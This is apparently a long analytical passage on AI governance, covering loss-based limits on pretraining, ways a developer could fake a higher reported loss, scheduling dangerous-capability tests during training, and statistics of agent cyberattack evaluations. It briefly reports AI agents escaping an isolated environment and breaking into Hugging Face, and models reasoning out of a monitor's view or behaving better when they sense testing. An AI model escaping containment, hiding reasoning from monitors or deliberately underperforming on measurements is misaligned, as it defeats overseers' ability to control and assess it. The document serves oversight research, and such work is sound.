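Outsiders cannot fully check these scores or compare them directly with Epoch AI's public scores, because Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a web page about the research organization of that name. Anthropic's scores are also somewhat uncertain. In the public index, Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If Anthropic's scores are about as uncertain, the 5.5 points between GPT-4.5 and o1 could partly be noise, but noise would not easily explain the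 12 points between GPT-4.5 and o3.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the distances between scores on such an index depend on modeling assumptions, much as they do with IQ. This does not affect Kaplan's argument, which depends only on the order of the models. The post also says that the choice of benchmarks depends heavily on which models exist. If Anthropic's benchmarks lean towards mathematics and coding, they could favor reasoning models over GPT-4.5.

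A longer stretch of OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have stopped very little of that progress. But the loss has been falling quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit set today would restrict OpenAI much more than the same kind of limit would have in 2024.

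Pachocki had conceded in his essay that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity, and he proposed using other measurements as well. Kaplan's figures show how much those other measurements would have to cover.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A common limit also needs a common unit. OpenAI reports loss per token, but companies use different tokenizers, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. Researchers can correct for this by stating loss in bits per byte of text:

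bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.80 is about 1.15 bits per token, which is about 0.29 bits per byte when tokens average 4 bytes and about 0.38 when they average 3. Two models that both compress a text to 0.29 bits per byte would therefore have different losses, about 0.80 with the longer tokens and 0.60 with the shorter ones. If training had to stop once loss fell to 0.70 per token, the company with longer tokens could continue and the other would have to stop, although their models predict the text equally well.

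Microsoft has published a loss that is directly comparable with OpenAI's, because it has the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported a loss of 0.819 on that test set for the company's MAI-2 Base model. thezvi quotes him as saying that this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte and use different test sets.

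Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of test text. A model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code, and OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code if they have seen other code from the company. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off his chart because, given their training data, their ability to predict code was a poor guide to their general ability. A shared test set would need many kinds of text, and someone would have to decide how much each kind counts.

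Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. thezvi considers that enough at first, since he cares most about how loss changes within one family of models. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Published curves are enough to show whether progress is speeding up, but a common limit requires loss values that are comparable across companies. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for this purpose.

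The shape of a loss curve can be misleading even within one company. Toby Ord is concerned that the bend in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have adjusted its figures for that. If the new tokenizer put 10 percent more text into each token, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.82 in GPT-4's units. Loss would then have fallen somewhat between 2023 and 2025, when the curve looks flat, and the bend would be less sharp. The tokenizer change would not explain the fall during 2026, which came long after GPT-4o.

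### How a company could raise its reported loss

A limit on loss would give companies, which normally want low loss, a reason to keep the reported figure high, and a developer can easily make a model predict badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite.

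An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a milder version would be harder to spot. A developer could train a model to give 2 percent of the tokens in the test a hundredth of their usual probability, which would raise the average loss by about 0.02 × ln(100), or 0.09. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then have a measured loss of 0.85 and appear well short of the level at which OpenAI saw new mathematics. The developer might be able to undo the damage with a little more training after the measurement.

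Larsen and colleagues conclude that companies must either trust one another or admit competent technical auditors. The auditors would read the training code and data, and might train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They would also see losses that had changed for reasons other than cheating. A company may have good reasons to use an unusual tokenizer, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words, and any of these could change the model's loss without making it less capable.

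IT之家 reports that Kaplan expects the same kind of trouble and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Developers can also evade compute thresholds, but a data center's records can at least show how long the processors ran. A developer can report a misleading loss figure even when its hardware records are accurate.

PYMNTS reports a simpler objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, who said a low loss score does not prove accuracy. A model can indeed have a low loss on text that contains false statements if it predicts them well. This would be a serious fault in a test of truthfulness, but it matters less for a limit on general ability. Pachocki also does not claim that loss corresponds to any particular task.

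### The push toward reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points or pursue goals its developers did not intend. As IT之家 relays it, Kaplan supports this concern with scores from recent Anthropic system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, the scores fell as the pretrained models got larger:

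| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If size caused the improvement, a limit that kept pretrained models small could make the final products less safe. Four models are not enough to show that size was the cause, because they may also differ in how Anthropic trained them after pretraining. Kaplan says that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the results. A larger model might behave better only because it more often realizes it is being tested.

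There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. A smaller pretrained model with a lot of RL might have to write out more of its reasoning. So a loss limit could make models easier to monitor but also give them more incentive to misbehave. No published measurement shows which effect is larger.

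Instead of a single threshold on loss, Kaplan proposes to combine several measures:

- benchmarks such as the ECI, which testers run after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop its successor

Kaplan also thinks developers can keep track of specific misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with a test, if they strengthen their monitoring models as the monitored models grow. Pachocki is less confident in current monitoring, so he would require a successor to it before developers go past a limit.

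o3 would have scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Kaplan's benchmarks, but the benchmarks have other weaknesses as a trigger. Testers can run them only after at least some post-training, and by then the developer has created the pretrained model that a loss limit might have prevented. Benchmarks also go out of date. Pachocki points out that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while loss has stayed informative.

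The delay in Kaplan's list does not depend on forecasting what the model can do, but someone still has to decide which models are new enough to need a delay. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Amodei also called OpenAI's use of perplexity a step toward a common measure of capability, so the two companies agree on measuring loss but disagree about how much a limit should depend on it.

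### What a limit on loss would hold back

A supporter of loss thresholds can answer Kaplan that a limit only has to restrict what anyone could later make of a model, even if it doesn't measure what the model can do today. Post-training starts from a pretrained model, and if that model has learned too little, perhaps no amount of RL will make it dangerous. Stopping at a given loss would then also limit what later discoveries could do with the model, including discoveries that nobody could have tested for at the time.

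The figures from OpenAI suggest that this bound is loose at best. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in 2023, and tests at the time showed only the capabilities people knew how to elicit. OpenAI later developed GPT-4's ability to reason step by step into a line of reasoning models, and o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. Pretrained models at a loss of about 0.90 can therefore support a score of at least 149. The highest score anyone could elicit from such a model may be much higher.

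Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely help build still smarter systems despite the limit. But they are unsure how much further post-training can go without better pretraining. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's mathematics results is some evidence that better pretraining matters, because the results came after OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts the account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the results, since everything about the models was improving at the same time.

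OpenAI could test this by giving the same post-training to two pretrained models, one with a loss of 0.90 and one with a loss of 0.76. If only the second could then do new mathematics, a loss limit between the two would have prevented that ability. If both could, the limit would have prevented very little. A fair test would need to try several kinds of post-training, because a method designed for the stronger model might work poorly on the weaker one.

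Under a loss limit, companies can also keep inventing better pretraining methods that they are not yet allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused methods an overhang. If methods improve threefold each year, the 2020 scaling law implies that the first run after a one-year limit at 0.76 could reach about 0.72 with no more compute than before. After a two-year limit, that single run could reach about 0.68, crossing most of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Thieves or departing employees could also take the methods to a company that does not observe the limit.

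Larsen and colleagues still favor a loss limit, though they prefer other ways to slow progress. They think it would delay dangerous abilities and give companies a first standard to improve on, and that the time gained could be worth a faster catch-up later. They would much prefer a version that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, so that fewer unused methods would build up before the limit was relaxed. Developers could also relax it gradually. If they allowed a reduction of only 0.01 at a time and examined each new model before allowing another, even a company with two years of unused methods would have to stop seven times between 0.76 and 0.68.

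## Tests scheduled during training

A developer can check a model's loss at any moment of pretraining. Testing whether the unfinished model could carry out a cyberattack takes people days or weeks, so companies do it only occasionally. The third premise requires them to notice a danger in time, and whether they do depends partly on how long they let training run between tests.

### How a scheduled test works

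Anthropic (2023) described such tests in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for training and releasing its models. A test has six steps:

1. The company chooses an interval, which is how much the model may grow before someone tests it again. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also promised to forecast, before each run, how likely the model was to reach the next level of danger.
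2. At the chosen point, engineers save a checkpoint. Training can carry on while testers work on the copy, or it can wait for them.
3. The testers elicit the model's best performance. An unfinished model may not follow instructions, so they fine-tune it briefly and give it prompts and software tools. Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model included anything the model could do after extra post-training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training. For a $100 million run, that is up to $1 million of extra work.
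4. They run cheap proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice exam on the relevant science. If the model does badly, the test can end there.
5. If it does well, they run longer and harder tests and compare the results with an alarm level, which lies below the level at which the model would be dangerous.
6. The company continues the run, tests further or stops.

Someone has to define the dangerous level of capability before anyone can set a warning threshold for it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator first decide how much risk of a harm is acceptable, then trace how a model could contribute to that harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

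Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomy is an example of an alarm with a deliberately low threshold. Testers would give the model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, with ten tries at each. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve on a 10 percent success rate. Passing at least half the tasks set off the alarm. If the tasks are equally hard and the tries independent, a model that succeeds on about 7 percent of its tries has an even chance of setting off the alarm.

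Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would continue a training run after an alarm if it already had the security measures that the next level required. Otherwise it would halt training and check whether the alarm was premature. If it was, staff would write new tests. If the model had passed the danger level, they would lock down its parameters and consider deleting them.

### Intervals of two, four and six times the compute

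Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic thought it might also need to test at every doubling once its models became more dangerous.

A model's capabilities can change a lot within one of these intervals. Under the 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's group, doubling compute lowers loss by about 3 percent, quadrupling it by about 7 percent and increasing it sixfold by about 9 percent. On the scale OpenAI published in November 2026, a 5 percent drop, from 0.80 to 0.76, was enough to bring groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the 2020 law held for OpenAI's test text, a company that tested a model at 0.80 and waited for a fourfold increase in compute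 would next test it at about 0.75, after it had already passed 0.76.

Anthropic allowed for this with a buffer. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

### The margin in a 100-day run

Suppose the last model a company tested used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its next run will use 2 × 10^26, spread evenly over 100 days, or 2 × 10^24 a day. The methods stay the same, so effective compute grows in step with plain compute. The model will become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, on day 50, but nobody knows this.

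The company tests whenever compute has grown by the chosen factor since the last test, and once more when the run ends. Assume for now that the tests are accurate and give results at once. If the alarm goes off only at the danger level itself, the company finds out as follows:

| Interval | Test days | Compute when the alarm goes off | Delay after day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20, 40, 80, 100 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP (day 80) | 30 days |
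| 4x | 40, 100 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP (day 100) | 50 days |
| 6x | 60, 100 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (day 60) | 10 days |

All three schedules detect the danger level too late, and the sixfold schedule does best only by luck. If the danger level were 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, testing at every sixfold increase in compute would not detect it until day 100, while testing at every doubling would detect it on day 80. A shorter interval improves the worst case, because a model tested at every k-fold increase can pass the danger level just after one test and reach almost k times that level before the next.

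To avoid this, the company has to set the alarm lower. Let D be the compute at which the model becomes dangerous and A the compute at which a test would first set off the alarm. The last test without an alarm must have happened below A, so the next one happens below k × A. For that test to come before the danger, k × A must be no greater than D:

A ≤ D / k

The alarm level therefore has to be at least one full test interval below the danger level. With tests at every doubling of compute, the alarm level is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The test on day 20 finds nothing, but the one on day 40 sets off the alarm, leaving the company ten days to act. With a fourfold interval, the alarm level is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the test on day 40 again sets off the alarm. With a sixfold interval, the alarm level is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The previous model used more compute than that, so it would have set off the alarm before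 the new run began. This is the right outcome, because the new run's first test would come only on day 60, after the run had passed the danger level.

Tests also take time. If results arrive after r days and training uses v FLOP a day in the meantime, the rule becomes:

A ≤ (D − v × r) / k

Suppose results take two weeks and the company tests at every doubling. If it leaves the alarm at 5 × 10^25, the test on day 40 gives its result on day 54, four days too late. The formula lowers the alarm to 3.6 × 10^25, so the test on day 20 sets it off and the company knows by day 34. The company could also keep the higher alarm level and pause training during each test, but its processors would stand idle for two weeks at a time. If the test understates the model's abilities, the company needs a further margin.

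Anthropic's 2023 figures satisfied the rule. With an alarm at a sixth of the danger level and tests at every fourfold increase, the alarm would go off at two-thirds of the danger level at the latest. A run of this speed would reach that point around day 33, leaving about 17 days for testing and deciding.

A large margin also stops runs that were never going to be dangerous, but more frequent tests allow a smaller one. If the company tested every ten days, training could use at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP between tests, so the alarm could be set as high as 8 × 10^25 FLOP if results came immediately. The company could then train much closer to the danger level than with tests at every doubling, but it would need ten tests instead of four. If each test used 1 percent of the run's compute for elicitation, a share mentioned in Anthropic's early policy, the tests would add 10 percent to the run's compute.

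Testing every ten days also prevents long gaps between tests late in the run. Tests at every doubling of compute get further apart in time, and in this example nobody tests the model between day 40 and day 80, when it is most likely to become dangerous.

The hardest part is that nobody knows D, the dangerous amount of compute. A company has to state its alarm as a test score and estimate what a model would score with a half or a quarter of D. If the ability improves gradually, the company can make a reasonable estimate from earlier models. If the ability appears suddenly, the score at a quarter of D may be zero, and no alarm level above zero would give a warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its own assessment.

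### Why reinforcement learning needs a different schedule

Spacing tests by compute suits pretraining, where it usually takes a lot of extra compute to make a model noticeably better. RL can do so with much less. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, RL added only about a fifth to the total compute. A company that tested at every doubling of that total would not have had to test the model during RL, because the next test would have come only when RL had used as much compute as pretraining.

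Effective compute doesn't solve this problem if a company measures it through loss, even though it was supposed to account for better methods. Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example of how it would track effective compute. Kaplan points out that RL leaves pretraining loss unchanged, so by that measure a model could go through all of its RL and become much more dangerous without reaching the next fourfold increase.

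Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dealt with this in two ways. It defined the fourfold increase by a model's results on automated tests in risky fields, which RL can improve. It also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, even if effective compute had hardly grown. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure their effect.

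Testing at fixed calendar intervals works only while progress keeps a steady pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold a year, and doubling the rate of progress raises that to 81-fold. Effective compute would then grow ninefold in six months instead of threefold. A rule requiring tests every six months would go from stricter than testing at every fourfold increase to looser than testing at every sixfold increase. This is a practical concern because METR estimates that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in 2026 as a year before.

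Companies also keep improving models after releasing them, so there may be no new training run in which to schedule a test. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to use automated tests, along with in-depth reviews, to keep up with models that it updated without retraining them from scratch.

Alternatively, developers could count RL compute separately from pretraining compute and test the model each time the RL compute doubles. R1-Zero went through 8,000 steps of RL, so its developers could have tested it after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps. This would work best if the model practiced the same kind of task throughout. When engineers add a new kind, such as finding flaws in software, the model might learn something dangerous within a few hundred steps. Developers should therefore also test the model whenever the tasks or rewards change.

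A company could also run the cheap proxy tasks almost continuously and use the scores to decide when to test further. It might save a checkpoint every day, run an automated exam on it, and call in the expert testers whenever the score has risen by five percentage points since their last visit. The expert tests would then be spaced by gains in ability, which is closer to what the company wants to know, and the same method works for pretraining and RL. The company still has to find an exam on which scores start to rise before the dangerous ability appears. Howe found such an early sign for one simple ability in very small models, but nobody has shown that one exists for cyberattacks or weapons design.

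### What companies require in late 2026

Anthropic's policy no longer sets any testing interval in compute. The company began to loosen its schedule in October 2024, when it extended the maximum time between assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in the policy's 2026 version, the shorter limit had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. The fourfold interval was still in the policy in May 2025, but Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026, and the version that took effect that July omits the interval.

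The first change is easy to defend, since a good test every six months may be more useful than a bad one every three. The second is harder to accept, because a company that doesn't know how large its margin should be could have chosen a larger one instead. Without any figure, nobody outside the company can check whether the warning would come early enough.

The July policy does schedule publications. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and any in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that a model in internal use poses such risks. A 100-day training run could begin after one report and finish before the next, and a checkpoint not yet in internal use wouldn't trigger the 30-day deadline.

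Anthropic may well test more often than it has promised to. Its August report has sections on monitoring during training and on a review before a model goes into internal use. But the company can change these practices from one report to the next.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, requires companies that sign it to define and justify their own "trigger points" for lighter tests over the whole life of a model. They can base these on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things. They also have to complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market. A company could choose a sensible schedule for RL, but it could also choose long intervals. The code sets no maximum interval in compute, so the European Commission would have to argue about each company's reasons.

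OpenAI has moved toward reviews at particular stages. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company had no plans to release it. Applying that rule requires testing the model during development. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which allows such testing but does not commit OpenAI to it.

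OpenAI's position became stricter after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as a goal and was still writing the framework that would make it a rule.

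In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. It adds protection against misuse by customers at external deployment.

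Stage reviews suit RL better than compute intervals do, because they don't depend on how much compute produced the model's abilities. But the whole 100-day run in the example could fall within the research stage. A model that became dangerous on day 50 would then train for another 50 days with only the isolated environment to contain it. OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment in July. Requiring documentation before a run continues would help if OpenAI did so at several points in the run and the documentation had to include new tests of the latest checkpoint.

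Trial runs are another possible substitute for an interval. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, in August the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The rule for margins applies here too. If the large run uses ten times the compute of the trial and nobody tests the model partway, the margin has to cover that tenfold increase. It may need to cover more, because RL can add a lot of ability with little compute.

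CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its next models. The wait gives testers some time with the finished model before it can speed up work on its successor, but it does not address dangers that appear during training.

Continuous monitoring would leave no intervals unchecked, but it uses more compute. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute, twice what ten scheduled tests would use at 1 percent each. Monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves during training, but it might miss a dangerous ability that the model has no occasion to use until someone tests for it.

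According to OpenAI's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside experts tested snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training, over several months before its release. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to let METR sample checkpoints from its largest RL run so far, together with records of what the model did in training. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR will look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, but the agreement does not call for comparing the checkpoints with an alarm level for dangerous abilities.

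## What a test of an unfinished model can show

Comparing a checkpoint's score with an alarm level helps only if the score is roughly right. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, the alarm comes late no matter how often the company tests. Testers can reduce this error by preparing the checkpoint before the test, but they cannot remove it.

### Why a raw checkpoint scores too low

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining does little except continue text. If a tester asks it to find the flaw in a program, it may write several more exercises of the same kind, because web pages are full of such lists. It often keeps writing after it has finished an answer, and it has had little practice at calling a software tool and reading the result. A test that counts only correct final answers scores all of this as failure, even when the model has learned enough to succeed.

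*No Second Run* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch. When the team asked a pilot version for a dinner recommendation, it began answering a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The team traced this behavior to poorly filtered training data.

Checkpoints taken mid-run are also weaker than they could be, because engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which tends to improve the model. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models that had completed a full learning-rate schedule on 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did worse on both general tasks and mathematics. A developer who stopped a run after a warning and then lowered the learning rate to finish training could therefore end up with a better model than the one that prompted the warning.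 Testers could allow for this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint at a falling learning rate.

Unfinished models are easier to test in one respect, because they have usually not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities. To test a finished model this way, outside testers need the developer to supply a version without those safeguards.

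### Fine-tuning the checkpoint first

The usual remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint briefly on instructions and good answers, and then test the copy. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a September report on an open model with about 7 billion parameters, describes a series of such tests. The team gave successive checkpoints a short fine-tune on the same data. Scores rose steeply during mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training:

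| Test, after a short fine-tune | Start of mid-training | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 43.3% | 73.8% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 29.6% | 72.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.2% | 72.6% |

Mid-training increased the number of training tokens by only about 14 percent, so a company that tested at every doubling of compute might not have had a test due before mid-training ended.

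The comparison is slightly uneven because the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning data three times and the earlier ones twice. The team therefore treats the results as diagnostic evidence, not as a controlled experiment. At the start of mid-training, the model also scored badly on IFEval, a test of instruction following, even after its short fine-tune. Some of its wrong answers in mathematics may have been failures to answer in the required form, in which case part of the rise from 35.8 to 74.1 percent came from the model getting better at following the answer format.

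When the team tested the last pretraining checkpoints directly, with no fine-tuning, they averaged 59.5 percent on a sample of MMLU questions, about 15 points more than after the short fine-tune. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so fine-tuning may not have caused the gap, but a company that tested only after fine-tuning would have recorded the lower score. *No Second Run* tests each checkpoint in several ways and keeps the best result. The method that gave the highest score on a programming test changed during the run, so the team could not have picked a single best method at the start. Keeping the best of several noisy scores biases the result slightly upward, which is tolerable in a safety test.

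Raw scores can also hide improvement. In *No Second Run*, the average raw score stayed at around 65 between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, while the average score after a small fine-tune rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Fine-tuning also changed which checkpoints scored best. The rank correlation between raw and fine-tuned scores, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for ten later ones. The team did not repeat the fine-tunes with different random seeds, so small differences between neighboring checkpoints may be noise.

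*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tries to avoid fine-tuning by giving raw models a prepared opening to continue. Four models ranked in the same order on a set of software repairs as they did after light fine-tuning. The two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, and the paper calls the result only a consistency check. Even a correct ranking would not show whether a company's model had passed an alarm level.

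Researchers have not settled how much fine-tuning is enough. Google DeepMind's paper suggests matching the effort of a motivated bad actor, but adds that testers could always improve the score further, leaving no clear point at which to stop. After full fine-tuning, ZGCM-1 scored 97.1 percent on MATH-500, 23 points above its last short test. Anthropic's early policy allowed for extra training worth up to 1 percent of the original cost. The fine-tuning data in *No Second Run* came to 6.3 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the tokens in its main run.

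A company can use several small fine-tunes to estimate what a larger one would achieve. *No Second Run* found that for most models the score s rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data N:

s(N) = b + k × log10(N / N0)

Here b is the score after a first, small amount of data N0, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. Solving for N gives the data needed to reach a chosen score s*:

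N* = N0 × 10^((s* − b) / k)

Suppose a checkpoint scores 20 percent after a fine-tune that costs 0.01 percent as much as the training run, and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. It would reach an alarm level of 50 percent with 100 times the data, at 1 percent of the cost of the run. Under Anthropic's early definition, that checkpoint would already count as having reached the alarm level, even though it scored 20 percent. If it gained 30 points per tenfold increase, ten times the data would be enough. A single fine-tune therefore cannot show how close a checkpoint is to the alarm level, because two checkpoints with the same score may need very different amounts of data to reach it.

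### Fine-tuning as a forecast

The same technique can give notice of an ability that the checkpoint does not yet have. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, that is, in a weaker model. More fine-tuning examples move the starting point further. They described this with two formulas:

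score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss at which the score begins to rise above its floor, B. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, measured how E changed, then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gave the loss at which a model would begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

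The curve was fitted to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked against versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. An error of 0.1 could still make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of almost three, though many of the errors were much smaller.

The method gave useful notice on some tasks and little on others:

| Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
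|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3x |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9x |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3x |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9x |

In a 100-day run where the model becomes dangerous on day 50, a forecast 4.3x ahead would come around day 12 and one 1.9x ahead around day 26. Either would leave the developer time to act. The developer would not need to train separate small models to make the forecast, because Snell and colleagues found that checkpoints from a single run work just as well.

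The evidence comes from four standard benchmarks and models far below today's frontier. On APPS, a harder programming benchmark where Meta's Llama 2 models scored almost nothing, the researchers forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because no larger model trained on the same data existed. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Cyberattacks require this too. The developer must also already have a few hundred good examples of the dangerous task, and for some weapons nobody should write such examples.

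The forecast point is also too late for a gate. It marks when a model can do the task from a prompt, but a company or a thief could get the ability sooner by fine-tuning the model. A cautious developer would therefore set its danger level at the point where the ability first appears after thorough fine-tuning, and the method gives less warning of that point.

### What ten attempts can establish

Testing agents is slow and expensive, so testers often make only a few attempts at each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack, from scouting the network to taking it over, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which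 no model had done before. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier checkpoint had failed.

A small improvement per step could explain the difference on the first network. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at each step about 96.3 percent of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98.4 percent of the time to finish 6 in 10.

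Luck could also explain the gap between three successes in ten and six in ten. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, three in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 percent. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, as does Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which describes an early version of Mythos Preview from an internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. People who relied on benchmark results from the early version concluded that Mythos was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was true of that version.

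Testers learn more from the same ten attempts if they also count the steps completed in each. The earlier Mythos checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A tester who recorded only finished attacks would have had less warning that models were getting close to completing one.

Small numbers matter most when a model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the failures leave plausible, at the one-sided 95 percent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

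p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts, p is about 14 percent. A model that succeeds one time in seven could still have failed all 20. The table also gives the chance that an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once at each of these rates:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
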